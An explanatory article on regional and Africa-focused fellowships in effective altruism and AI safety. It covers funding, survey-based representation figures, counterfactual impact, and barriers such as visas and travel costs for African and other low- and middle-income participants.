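# Regional and Africa-focused fellowships in effective altruism and AI safety

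## What a regional fellowship is and where the idea came from

A regional fellowship is a time-limited programme of training or research, usually with funding, that takes place in a particular region or admits only people from it. Since about 2022, organisers have run such programmes in Kenya, Brazil, Zanzibar and South Africa for effective altruism and AI safety. These two small, overlapping fields draw most of their people from the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe.

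Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, starts from the claim that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. If that is right, choosing well matters far more than giving a little extra. Members apply the same reasoning to their careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's online forum and many of its conferences and courses. It spent $21.8 million on operations in 2025, according to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026).

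AI safety is a young field of research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including catastrophic harm. *Building the field of AI safety* (2026), a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working full time on the risks of advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Effective altruism and AI safety share donors and many people, so a single fellowship may well recruit for both.

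Field-building means bringing people, money and institutions into a field, for example by teaching a course or making a grant, rather than doing the field's research. The usual argument for it is that an hour of teaching or organising may enable many hours of research by other people. 80,000 Hours credits field-building with much of the growth since 2017, though it says some came from the surge of interest in AI after large language models appeared. Regional fellowships are field-building, even if the fellows also produce research.

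### The pipeline and who pays for it

Organisers in both fields use the term "talent pipeline" for the steps from first hearing about a field to getting a job in it. The steps in between are usually an introductory course, a local group or conference, and a fellowship.

First contact can be almost anything. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026) lists YouTube channels, podcasts, books, blogs, protests, university groups and friends. Donors pay for much of the deliberate outreach, including the translation of material for people who don't read English. One of the grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) is $653,072 to an organisation called Tlön for translating and distributing writing on AI safety and effective altruism. (Open Philanthropy, a large funder of both fields, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.)

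The introductory course is typically a few weeks of reading and group discussion, often online. In 2025, Open Philanthropy granted about $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, whose AI safety courses have reached more than 7,000 people. Volunteers run some other courses. In *AI Safety East Africa*, an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors back individual projects, the organisers report training 40 learners from six countries, 22 of whom finished. They ask for money to keep basic tools running and to reduce burnout among the volunteers.

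A local group or a conference comes next. CEA has funded professional city and national groups since 2018, and has money from Coefficient Giving to do so. That scheme is closed to new applicants, according to CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program* (2026), so a group starting in a new country has to apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund. Conferences can be very cheap. *AEBr 2024 Summit Retrospective* puts the cost of Brazil's first national EA conference at about $45 for each of its 220 attendees. The organisers had a fixed budget from CEA, bargained over the venue and found donated food.

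A fellowship usually offers a few months of full-time or part-time work on a project, with a mentor and a stipend. It costs far more per person than the programmes that come before it. *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (Manifund, 2025) gives a budget of around $20,500 per fellow for a 2026 research fellowship in Cape Town, 46% of it for the stipend. Foundations and specialist AI safety funds pay for most fellowships, though a rich individual sometimes does. Participants may still have to pay some of the cost themselves. When ML4Good, a network of AI safety bootcamps, came to Brazil in 2024, it charged nothing for room, board or teaching but asked people to pay for their own travel unless this would have prevented them from attending.

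Places are still scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, with acceptance rates below 3% at many of them.

At the last step, the employer pays. If the employer is a non-profit, the money often comes indirectly from the same donors. 80,000 Hours notes that some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction of them have what the employer is looking for.

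CEA estimates that about 58,000 people made at least light contact with its programmes in 2025, for instance by clicking a link in the newsletter, but only about 10,000 took part more than once or in more depth. About 4,900 had begun to act on the ideas in a substantial way, which CEA gauges mainly by attendance at its selective EA Global conferences, and roughly 2,700 were in jobs that CEA recognises as high-impact. Dividing the last number by the first would not give a success rate, because CEA measures the job-holders by a different method and few of them can have gone from newsletter to job within the year.

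People also don't move through the steps in order. One commenter on the 2026 pipeline overview, a mid-career grantmaker, had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years but got serious about it only after seeing a job advertised on LinkedIn. They didn't get the job, and took an introductory course afterwards. The overview also expresses doubts about the pipeline metaphor and warns against treating people as dots to push through a machine.

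Many EA groups call their introductory reading course a "fellowship", but organisers also use the word for paid research programmes, such as three months in Cape Town. *Effective Altruism South Africa Fellowship Programs 2026* covers a six-week introductory course, an eight-week sequel and a four-day career bootcamp, all open to participants from any country. These have little in common with a paid research programme, so a funder comparing "cost per fellow" should check which kind of fellowship each figure covers.

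### Located in, reserved for, about

The term "African fellowship" can refer to where the programme takes place, who can join, or what the fellows work on. A programme may fit one of these meanings without fitting the others.

"Africa's" in the title of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026) refers to the fellowship's location in Cape Town, not to the nationality of its fellows. The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, and they worked on questions with no special connection to Africa, such as how AI agents behave towards one another. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025), a call for applicants, offered flights from anywhere in the world. The organisers also wanted to open a path into AI safety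 for African researchers and to build up Cape Town as a hub, a city where many of a field's organisations and people gather, as they do in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. They wanted a base that was cheaper than Britain or America and open to researchers whom strict visa rules keep out of those countries.

ILINA, a programme based in Kenya, is open only to Africans. Its 2024 call for applications (ILINA Program, 2024) invited undergraduates and recent graduates from across the continent to study animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, and offered the seminar in Nairobi or online. A fellow could therefore take the seminar from Lagos and spend the whole programme on a problem that is not specific to Africa.

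Other programmes focus on a region's problems. The University of Cape Town's *About the Hub* describes plans for an honours course on African AI safety, peace and security, and for a curriculum in AI diplomacy for African policymakers. A 2023 residency in Zanzibar was both in Africa and about it, since it gathered people whose projects were meant to improve wellbeing across the continent. Applicants did not need personal roots in Africa, though EA Nairobi's *Call for applications for Zanzibar residency* (2022) "especially" encouraged those who had them.

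A programme can be more than one of these. ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists African AI policymaking as one of seven project areas, so part of this reserved programme is also about the region. Under the definition at the start, location or eligibility is enough to make a fellowship regional but subject matter alone is not, so a course on African AI policy taught in London and open to anyone would not count.

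The distinction matters to donors. A donor who wants to find overlooked Africans could pay for a programme in Africa that gives most of its places to people from elsewhere. A donor who wants better AI policy in Kenya might fund Kenyan graduates who reasonably choose to study the inner workings of neural networks instead.

### From a forum thread to Cape Town

Effective altruism had some presence in Africa before anyone ran a fellowship there. MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* mentions Nairobi among the places where the movement had held conferences. The discussion that led towards regional programmes is easier to trace from 2020 onwards.

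- **February 2020:** Nash (2020), in *Neglected EA regions*, proposes online groups for Latin America, Africa and the Middle East.
- **June 2020:** AmAristizabal (2020), in *Geographic diversity in EA*, writes from Colombia about questions the movement may be overlooking.
- **2022:** the ILINA Program begins its yearly seminar and fellowship.
- **January to March 2023:** 18 residents gather in Zanzibar, an episode recounted in *Update from the EA residency in Zanzibar* (2023).
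- **May 2023:** the organisers of the *Dubai EA Fellowship* (2023) offer two weeks of shared living and working, partly for people who struggle to get European or American visas.
- **June 2023:** Open Philanthropy awards $301,197 to Condor Camp, a residential programme for Brazilian students.
- **2023:** Kaleem, in *An elephant in the community building room*, gives the names Global EA and Narrow EA to spreading the movement's ideas as widely as possible and to concentrating on the people likely to have most influence.
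- **November 2024:** Condor Camp's organisers bring their model to South Africa, with 24 participants, as they report in Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa*.
- **July 2025:** Nigeria has a regional EA conference on the movement's calendar of *Upcoming conferences*.
- **August 2025:** Brazil follows with *EAGxSãoPaulo 2025*, a conference planned for 300 people.
- **January to April 2026:** the Cooperative AI Foundation and its South African partners hold their research fellowship in Cape Town.

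Nobody in either of the 2020 threads proposed a fellowship. Nash wanted Facebook groups so that isolated people could find one another. AmAristizabal wanted research on questions such as whether donors in countries with weak currencies should give locally, and whether a policy career does more good in a low- or middle-income country (LMIC, a World Bank classification based on income per person), where institutions have more room to improve. A commenter called clairey pointed out that most of the world's population cannot easily visit a hub, for financial, legal or family reasons, and that people far from one have to create their own opportunities. Another commenter, dpiepgrass, counted 15 jobs in LMICs and 336 in rich countries in the top category of 80,000 Hours' job board that August.

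In *CEA for the developing world*, Renan Araujo argued that CEA concentrated on students at top universities in rich countries. Araujo suggested that separate organisations, such as a CEA for India or for Brazil, might more easily reach the many talented people elsewhere because they would be closer to them in language and culture.

The idea also met resistance. Replies to *Neglected EA regions* described the movement's slow expansion as deliberate, because its message is hard to carry into a new culture and a bad first attempt might spoil later ones. One critic held that the founders of a new group needed to understand effective altruism deeply and be able to adapt its priorities to local conditions, and that small obstacles to starting a group were sometimes useful.

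The Zanzibar update traces the fashion for residencies to early 2022, when a fellowship funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX flew members of the movement to the Bahamas. Prague and Mexico City held residencies soon afterwards. The format may have appealed to organisers who had the 2020 complaints in mind, because a fellowship gives isolated people company. Unlike a Facebook group, it also lets organisers choose who comes and what they learn, which partly addresses the critics' worry. This is a guess, and the founders' motives probably varied.

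### What would have happened anyway

To judge whether a fellowship is worth its cost, you also need to know its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a friend drives you to the station and you catch your train. If a bus would have got you there in time, the lift made little difference, but if the buses were on strike, you would have missed the train without it. You can't work out the lift's effect just from knowing that you caught the train.

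Programmes face the same difficulty when they count successful alumni. Nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now work full time in AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours, but many of them were presumably heading that way already. 80,000 Hours therefore assumes that the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join the field, and credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers. If 1,000 people joined after the courses raised everyone's chances by a tenth, about 909 would have joined without them, a difference of 91. The 10% is an illustrative assumption rather than a measurement, and at 1% the courses would account for only about ten extra careers.

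Displacement, where a fellow takes a job that would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good, can shrink the gain further. The fellowship may have changed the fellow's life completely, but the field gains only the difference between the fellow and the runner-up.

Anyone who funds or runs a regional fellowship has a series of decisions to make, and the later ones depend on the earlier. They first need to know how underrepresented the region is. One measure is the representation ratio, a region's share of a community divided by its share of world population. They also need to know whether people are kept out by a lack of money, visas or mentors, or by never having heard of the field, and whether talented people are really going unnoticed. If they are, the next decision is whether to look for them where they live or spend the same money in the existing hubs. A funder who goes ahead must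 then choose between a short camp or residency, a paid research fellowship, and training for people who will found organisations or work as advocates in their own countries. The organisers need a plan for what fellows do afterwards, whether they move to a hub or find work at home. Someone also has to decide, preferably before the first cohort arrives, how to tell whether the pool of talent has grown.

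## Measuring who is missing

The EA Survey is the only regular attempt to find out who belongs to the effective altruism movement and where they live. It began in 2014 as a project of Rethink Charity. The research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs it, and has recently done so every two years. Nobody has a list of the movement's members to sample at random, so the survey is open to anyone who feels at all engaged with the movement.

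The 2024 survey opened that December and took about ten minutes to complete. To encourage participation, one respondent would get $1,000 to give to charity. Of the 2,078 people who took part, about 29% came through an email sent directly to them, 18.5% through 80,000 Hours and 14.6% through Astral Codex Ten, a popular English-language blog.

These are still the best figures available. The EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Survey* page, which lists publications on the subject, has nothing from a later round. Moss, who leads the survey team, was still publishing results from the 2024 data in December 2025. Ballan summarised those results in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, and a reader asked why there had been no 2025 survey. Newer questionnaires have other purposes. *Take the 2025 EA Forum user survey* (2025) was for the Forum's users, and Rethink Wellbeing's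 *How Are EAs Really Doing?* is about mental health.

### Where the respondents live

| Region | Share of respondents, 2022 | Share of respondents, 2024 | Highly engaged, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 34.4% | 24% |
| Britain | 14% | 13.5% | 41% |
| Rest of Europe | 32% | 32% | 28% |
| Rest of the world | 19% | 20% | 25% |

A fifth of respondents live in the "rest of the world", but Canada and Australia account for 8.7 percentage points of that share. When a reader asked for figures on low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) and suggested a split by regions such as sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, the survey team replied that all LMICs together make up about 7% of the sample. About half of those respondents live in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines.

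That leaves about 3.5% of the sample, or roughly 70 people, for all other LMICs combined, including almost all of Africa. Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million inhabitants, accounted for 1.9%.

The last column of the table gives the share of each region's respondents who put themselves in the top category of engagement. Britain's share is unusually high, partly because of Oxford, where 72% did so. The columns together show that Britain has 13.5% of all respondents but about 20% of the highly engaged ones. The rest of the world has 20% of respondents and about 18% of the highly engaged, so respondents far from the hubs are about as committed as Americans. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because casual members everywhere are less likely to answer, and in a country with one small group they may never see the survey.

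### How far the movement has spread since 2018

Effective altruism has become less geographically concentrated since 2018. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that 69% of respondents lived in five rich countries: the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia and Canada. The share living elsewhere rose from 22% in 2018 to 26% in 2019 and 31% in 2020. The 2024 results for the same five countries add up to 63.6%, which leaves about 36% elsewhere.

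Much of this growth happened in Europe rather than in poorer countries. The Netherlands had 5.8% of respondents in 2024, more than Canada or Australia. In 2019, Rethink Charity reported that China and India together had 1.4% of the movement and that Africa and South America had about 1% each. Africa then had roughly 17% of the world's people, which would make its representation ratio about 0.06. There's no equally clear figure for Africa from 2024, but Rethink Priorities invites organisers and funders to request special analyses and can often produce one within a day. Anyone planning to fund an African programme should probably request one first.

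The regional shares barely changed between 2022 and 2024, and the survey team thinks the earlier shift away from America and Britain may have levelled off.

### People who have already left

All the figures so far count people by where they live now. Since 2022 the survey team has also compared this with where they come from. In 2024, 34.1% of respondents in Britain and 12.4% of those in the United States came from another country. In Switzerland 62% did, most of them from neighbouring Germany or France, while in Poland almost none did.

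Multiplying these percentages by the national shares suggests that immigrants to Britain and the United States make up about 9% of the whole sample. That is more than the share living in LMICs, though many of the immigrants must come from other rich countries.

India's measured representation depends on whether respondents are counted by origin or by residence. In 2022, 1.8% of respondents gave India as their country of origin, but fewer than half as many lived there. The largest group of those who had left had gone to the United States. Because India has nearly 18% of the world's population, its representation ratio was about 0.1 by origin and below 0.05 by residence.

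Both numbers are valid, but they suit different purposes. Origin is more useful to a donor who wants to know whether the movement is finding talented Indians, and residence to one who wants people available to work on problems in India. The choice also affects how a fellowship's results look. If a Kenyan programme sends its best graduates to London, Kenya's share by residence falls.

Most survey respondents in 2024 lived outside the major hubs, with only 6.7% in London and 5.7% in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the 2019 data, Rethink Priorities found that 32% of highly engaged members lived in the Bay Area, London, Oxford or Cambridge, and that the share of members living elsewhere was growing steadily.

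### The ratio, worked through

The representation ratio of LMICs is calculated from their share of the survey, which is 7%, and their share of the world's population. The World Bank's *Population, Total for Low and Middle Income Countries* (2026) lists 6.72 billion people in 2024, and its *Population, Total for High Income Countries* (2025) lists 1.42 billion. LMICs therefore have 6.72 / (6.72 + 1.42), or 82.6%, of the population of the two groups combined.

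- **LMICs:** 7 / 82.6 = 0.085
- **Rich countries:** 93 / 17.4 = 5.3

A ratio of 1 would mean that a group had its proportional share of respondents. LMICs have about a twelfth of their share, and rich countries have more than five times theirs. Dividing the second ratio by the first shows that someone in a rich country is about 63 times as likely to be in the survey as someone in an LMIC. The survey has one respondent for every 730,000 people in rich countries and one for every 46 million people in LMICs.

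The gap of 63 is approximate because the survey team reported "about 7%". If the true figure were 6.5% or 7.5%, the gap would be 68 or 58. The list of LMICs also changes: six countries moved into a higher income category in the latest annual update, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). When a country enters the high-income group, its members stop counting as LMIC members even if nobody has joined or left, so a comparison over time should use one fixed list.

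The ratio also depends on the population used as a baseline. The whole population includes infants, subsistence farmers and many people who don't read English, and few organisers would expect to recruit evenly from all of them. A ratio based on university graduates, or on people with graduate training in computer science, would probably show a smaller gap. The whole-population ratio measures how closely the movement's makeup matches the world's, not how many likely recruits it has missed.

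### How the numbers mislead

Per-person figures for single countries are much less reliable than the figure for LMICs as a group. *Number of EAs per capita by country* (OscarD, 2024) charted the 2022 data and found Estonia far ahead of every other country. Several commenters suggested explanations, such as a rich donor, a technology-minded population and compact university towns. Richard Annilo, an organiser in Estonia, thought it was mostly luck that a small country had found a few active organisers early and had got its members to fill in the survey.

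Small countries fill both ends of such rankings because one or two respondents can change their rates so much. If five members answer the survey on an island of 400,000 people, its rate is 12.5 per million, about three times Britain's in 2024. If those five don't answer the next survey and nobody else does, the rate falls to zero. The survey team has seen countries go from the top ten to no respondents in consecutive rounds.

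OscarD dealt with the problem by leaving countries with fewer than 25 respondents out of the chart. This makes the chart tidier but removes nearly every country where a regional fellowship might operate. It also weakens another finding from the same discussion, that national income per head predicts most of the variation between countries, because the data excluded poor countries with few members. Moss prefers to combine several years of results, which seems better for studying countries such as Ghana or Peru.

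Organisers can unintentionally distort the survey figures when they share the link with their groups. An organiser in Nairobi could double Kenya's count in a week without recruiting anyone to the community. In 2024, only 21.9% of American respondents and 25.8% of British ones belonged to a local group, compared with 40 to 80% in many other countries. This may be because nearly everyone in a small community joins the group, or because the organiser shared the link and members who don't come to meetings never saw it.

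Language and shared networks probably matter more. The *EA Survey 2019 Series* warned that its sampling favoured subscribers to the movement's own media, and email, 80,000 Hours and Astral Codex Ten were still the main routes to the survey in 2024. Someone who learned about effective altruism in Portuguese, from friends, might never see any of them.

Conference attendance offers a crude check on this. Brazil's first national conference drew 220 people in 2024. Brazil, India, China and the Philippines together had only about 73 survey respondents that year, so there were at least three Brazilian attendees for each Brazilian respondent, and probably many more. In Britain, 675 residents attended the movement's London conference that year and there were about 280 survey respondents, or 2.4 attendees for each respondent. The comparison is loose because the London event was selective and the Brazilian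 one was meant for a wider public, but it suggests that the survey reaches Brazilians less well than Britons, perhaps by a factor of about two.

If that were true of LMICs in general, the real gap would be closer to 30-fold than 63-fold. The gap would disappear only if members in rich countries were 63 times as likely to answer as members in LMICs, which is implausible. The survey shows that the gap is very large, but a funder can't use it to tell whether Kenya has more members than Ghana.

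Rethink Priorities can't correct these biases by weighting the answers, as pollsters do, because nobody knows the true make-up of the movement. Even its size is disputed. Rethink Priorities' *How many people are there in the EA community?* discusses a calculation based on people who had publicly pledged to give to charity. Of the 4,400 pledgers, 843 (19%) identified themselves in the 2018 survey. If the survey had reached the same share of everyone, the movement would have had about 13,000 members. Rethink Priorities doubted that pledgers were typical and estimated that there were about 6,500 active members, with a range from 4,700 to 10,000.

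The number of respondents fell from 3,566 in 2022 to 2,078 in 2024, a drop of 42%. The share from the rest of the world rose from 19% to 20% over that period, but the number of people it represents fell from roughly 680 to 415. Some of the missing respondents have presumably left the movement and others just didn't fill in the form, but the survey data can't distinguish between the two groups.

### AI safety has no good count by place

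There is no reliable count of AI safety staff, organisations or fellows by country for 2025 or 2026. The available sources each measure something narrower or much broader.

The best headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that about 600 full-time staff work on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The author found organisations partly with an AI research tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. The lists have columns for founding date, type of work and number of staff, but none for location. Adding each head office's address wouldn't show where staff work, because the larger employers have staff in several countries.

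The lists also overcount some groups and undercount or omit others. A researcher at a Berkeley centre listed with 10 staff said it had about 18, and that many Chinese groups were missing. Someone at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 staff thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The lists include no recognisably African organisation, not even ILINA, which has been training people in Kenya since 2022. Failure First's informal directory, *AI Safety Organisations*, lists 117 organisations in 16 countries, but at least one is there only because a user asked for it.

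Research papers are easier to assign to countries than people are, and their distribution is very different. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts English-language papers from 2019 to 2024 by the country of their authors' institutions. The United States has 21%, China 12%, Germany 5%, and Britain and India 4% each. China and India, both LMICs, therefore rank second and fifth, whereas all LMICs together make up 7% of the EA Survey. American institutions had 11,829 papers, which implies a world total of more than 50,000. A field of 1,100 people could hardly have written that many, so the paper must use a much wider definition of AI safety, one that includes academics who have never heard of the fellowships.

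Funders should be careful with the word "missing", because a researcher in Beijing or Bangalore may be missing from the movement's networks while doing relevant work. Africa is poorly represented in both the networks and the research. No African country is among the top ten by number of papers, where Japan is tenth with 931.

The available sources on Africa describe activity but don't count people. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* identifies meaningful activity in only five countries, Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa, and says that no African country hosts a dedicated AI safety institute, though the Global Center on AI Governance now lists an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security among its projects. In February 2026, organisations from several regions launched a Global South network for trustworthy AI. According to Digital Watch's account of the launch, *Towards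 a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), one speaker called such organisations underrepresented, which is surely right but doesn't give a number.

There is even less evidence about fellows. Programmes advertise where they take place, but that doesn't show where their fellows come from. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, for example, offers most people a summer in Berkeley, or in London if they can't get an American visa. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* tracks alumni through LinkedIn, but covers only the third to a half who mention their fellowship there.

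A funder interested in one country may do better to count by hand. In Ghana or Rwanda, so few people are probably paid to work on AI safety that a few weeks of phone calls would be enough to list them by name, with their employers and where they trained. If the programmes they applied to also shared how many people from that country applied and how many were accepted, the funder would have a usable baseline before the first fellow arrives.

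## Finding out what holds people back

Ghana might have few people in AI safety because few Ghanaians have heard of the field, because many apply before they are ready for the work, or because good applicants get offers but can't get visas. The headcount would be the same in each case, but more advertising would help with the first problem but not the last.

Members and organisers have proposed about ten explanations, and several are probably true at once.

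### Where the fields began and how they recruit

Effective altruism started in Oxford, and many of the early AI safety organisations grew up around the San Francisco Bay Area. People often hear about a small field from friends, and founders tend to hire people they have already met. These places can therefore keep their early lead for a long time, even if nobody wants to exclude anyone.

In *What three years of program delivery in West Africa taught me*, Kouadio writes from Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, after three years managing governance and community development programmes. Kouadio complains that discussions of AI governance and biosecurity happen in London, San Francisco and Oxford, while the people most exposed to bad decisions are "rarely in the room". A reader objected that a language model had written most of the post. Kouadio was also new to the movement, so the post is better evidence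 of how the movement looks to a newcomer than of how it makes decisions. History also can't be the whole explanation, since Estonia wasn't a founding site either and has more survey respondents per person than Britain.

Recruitment at a few elite universities, which Araujo criticised, would work in a similar way, since a student whose university has no group is less likely to be invited to anything. Nigeria's first national EA conference, in 2024, provides some evidence for this. It drew more student applications than the organisers expected, especially from the city of Kano. *Retrospective on EA Nigeria Summit* attributes this to the organisers' presence at Bayero University Kano. One city is limited evidence, but it suggests that ordinary recruitment works in Nigeria when it is tried.

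Most of the movement's material is in English. Members from India, Malaysia and Colombia warn in their career guide for people from LMICs that many of the movement's important decisions are open only to fluent English speakers. Organisers in Mexico City held 67% of their 2025 conference talks in Spanish after local members asked for it. However, language can't explain much of the gap in Nigeria, Kenya or Ghana, where English is an official language, and Portuguese-speaking Brazil is one of the four LMICs with the most survey respondents. Translation seems more likely to help in French-speaking Côte d'Ivoire.

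Career advice may also suit readers in rich countries better. Ramiro, a Brazilian member, told AmAristizabal that he had found nothing in 80,000 Hours' public policy advice that would help someone starting a civil service career in Brazil. The guide points out that such advice assumes people can choose what to study, but in India exam marks largely decide this. AmAristizabal suspected a deeper mismatch in Colombia. The movement values independent thought and distrust of authority, but many people give because of religion, family or national feeling. AmAristizabal expected to fail at persuading a friend's uncle to fund malaria prevention abroad, but thought the uncle might give to a Colombian charity.

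The guide recommends building skills first and considering global problems before national ones, unless someone has unusual local knowledge or connections, or comes from a country as large as India or Brazil. It recommends leaving research into local priorities to mature groups, because poor research could send people into useless careers. This advice came from discussions among the writers, who present it as tentative and have no data on what happened to people who followed it.

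### Preparation, money and family

Some applicants may lack preparation. According to the guide, schools and universities in many LMICs don't teach enough professional communication or project management, and people there can't get into many of the programmes that would fill the gap.

An organiser in Nigeria reported that recent graduates were the most interested in effective altruism, while senior professionals were hardly interested at all. Many members struggled to commit to a course or plan a career. When asked, they mentioned day jobs, poor internet access and the difficulty of getting visas for training abroad. The organiser also noticed that some members lacked confidence and thought big problems were for people further on in their careers, and that members with the same interests seldom worked together.

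These observations are useful, but an organiser can't easily tell whether a member is missing meetings because of a second job or because they have lost interest. A stipend would help someone with a second job, and a mentor might help someone who lacks confidence.

Low or unpaid stipends favour people with savings or parents who can support them. Reimbursement has the same effect, because participants must pay the airfare first and wait to get it back. Paying people in advance risks fraud. *EAGxAustralasia 2025 retrospective* reports that the organisers detected several scam applications for upfront travel money. Organisers could mostly avoid both problems by buying the tickets themselves.

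A weak currency makes all this worse. If the Colombian peso loses half its value against the dollar, a flight priced in dollars costs twice as many weeks of a Colombian salary. But a fellow who stays in Colombia on a dollar stipend gains from this. Organisers who set stipends in local currency should recheck them before the programme starts.

Even a well-paid fellowship can look like a poor choice if no job follows. The 2020 count of posts on 80,000 Hours' job board found very few in LMICs, but it is now old. *Retrospective on the first-ever EAGxNigeria, 2025* (EA Nigeria, Elabi and colleagues, 2025) gives newer figures on what attendees at a conference in Abuja planned to do afterwards. Fifty-three planned to apply for a full-time role, and five planned to hire someone for one. For short-term openings such as fellowships and internships, 89 planned to apply and ten to hire. Attendees may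 not act on their plans, one employer can hire several people, and some attendees will have been thinking of jobs abroad. The imbalance is still large, and it could put people off training.

Family duties add to the risk. Clairey, who commented on the difficulty of visiting hubs, noted that someone may already be giving 10% of their salary to their parents, and that families in less rich countries often think less of charity as a profession. An engineer in Nairobi who pays a sister's school fees risks more by leaving a job for a three-month fellowship than a colleague with no dependants. This explanation is plausible, but almost all the evidence for it is anecdotal, partly because people in that position may never apply.

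Everyone quoted so far had good English, an internet connection and enough interest to post on a forum. Somebody in Kumasi who has never heard of AI safety can't report that as a barrier. First-hand accounts therefore probably overstate obstacles that come late in the process, such as visas, and understate ignorance of the field. The writers also can't know whether they would have got a particular job with a different passport. Their accounts are much more useful for listing possible causes than for ranking them.

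### Visas

Visas are the best-documented barrier, because governments publish refusal rates. The figures below are for American visitor visas and come from the US State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate* tables, except for Nigeria's 2024 figure, which is from Legit.ng's *US Releases Actual Percentage of Nigerians Denied Visa in 2024*.

| Nationality | Refused, fiscal 2024 | Refused, fiscal 2025 |
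|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 63.3% | 68.2% |
| Ghana | 55.6% | 64.3% |
| Nigeria | 46.5% | 57.0% |
| India | 16.3% | 22.0% |

Africa is too broad a category for planning. The visa refusal rate for South Africans in 2025 was 11.7%, lower than for Brazilians (14.9%) or Colombians (32.8%). It was also lower than the rate for Britons (20.4%), but most Britons can visit without a visa, so those who apply are an unusual group.

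American rules became much stricter on 1 January 2026, when restrictions on entry took effect for nationals of 39 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded “Travel Ban” to Take Effect January 1, 2026* (2025). For 19 of them the suspension is partial, but it still covers visitor, student and exchange visas. Columbia ISSO's *Presidential Proclamation Expands List of Countries Subject to Travel Bans* names Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe among the 19. A Nigerian with an offer from a Berkeley fellowship now needs an exception or a different kind of visa, so last year's 57% is far too optimistic.

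In August 2026 the United States also made its visa bond scheme permanent. Visitors from listed countries must deposit $10,000 to $20,000, which they get back if they keep to the terms of their visa. Herman (2026), in *What America's Permanent Visa Bond Means For Africa*, counts 30 African nationalities among the 50 on the list, including Nigerians, Ethiopians and Ugandans. The largest bond is about as much as the budget for one fellow in Cape Town.

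American officials defend the visa bond scheme as a way to stop people overstaying, but it also stops many from coming. Lee (2026) reports in *US to make visa bond requirements permanent, affecting mostly African countries* that nearly half of the roughly 20,000 applicants covered in the first year chose not to pay, and that business and tourist visas issued to the listed nationalities fell by 83%. The bond can't account for all of that fall, because the entry suspension affects some of the same countries.

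Britain is more open, but the type of visa matters. Intelpoint's *Nearly 89% of UK Study Visa decisions for Africans were approved* gives these results for 2025:

- **Visitor visas:** 66.5% of decisions on African applications led to a visa, against 79.1% worldwide.
- **Work visas:** 71.6%, against 86.5% worldwide.
- **Study visas:** 88.5% for African applicants.

Partnering with a university wouldn't necessarily raise fellows' chances of getting a visa to 88.5%, since student applicants have already passed a university's checks. The refusal rate for Nigerians across all British visas rose from 21% in 2023 to 33.1% in 2025 and 35.4% in early 2026, according to *UK Rejects 1.34m Visa Applications By Nigerians* (Onuado, 2026). Colombians used to be able to visit the UK without a visa but now need one, according to *How many people come to the UK each year?* (UK Home Office, 2026).

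Staying on to work in Britain has become harder too. In April 2024 the government raised the minimum salary for a Skilled Worker visa from £26,200 to £38,700, which is a lot for a small charity to pay a new researcher.

National rates are only a rough guide to fellows' chances. Fellowships in Britain and the United States rarely publish how many offers fail because of a visa. *The UK's self-harming scandal of visa rejections for visiting academics* (LSE Blogs, 2019) reports that British MPs heard evidence in 2019 that officials had arbitrarily rejected letters from sponsoring organisations, so a letter from a reputable host may not always help. Onuado notes that British officials often judge visitors on their financial records and their ties to home. Most fellowships want recent graduates, who tend to be weak on both.

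Holding the programme in a poorer or less restrictive country helps some people more than others. Devex's *How visa laws hamper development work and what to do about it* mentions more than 300 human rights defenders who missed a conference in Costa Rica because of visas. The organisers in Abuja had to write support letters for their foreign guests, including some from elsewhere in Africa. Kenyans can attend a fellowship in Nairobi without visa problems, but Cameroonians may still face them.

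### Travel support

The most useful data on what happens after people are admitted come from CEA's EA Global conferences. People apply separately for travel support, which is meant for those who earn less than $50,000 a year. The organisers can't approve every request, according to EA Global's *Travel and Accommodation Support*.

In 2024, CEA approved 84% of 3,460 applications to the three conferences in the Bay Area, London and Boston. Replying to a question under *EA Global admissions bar*, the organisers reported that 216 people, about 7% of those approved, had cancelled because they couldn't afford to attend. For the Bay Area and London only, 360 people were refused travel funding and didn't come. The two groups may overlap, and some of the 360 may have had other reasons, so the organisers guessed that the number kept away by a lack of travel money was "in the hundreds". They didn't break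 the figures down by country.

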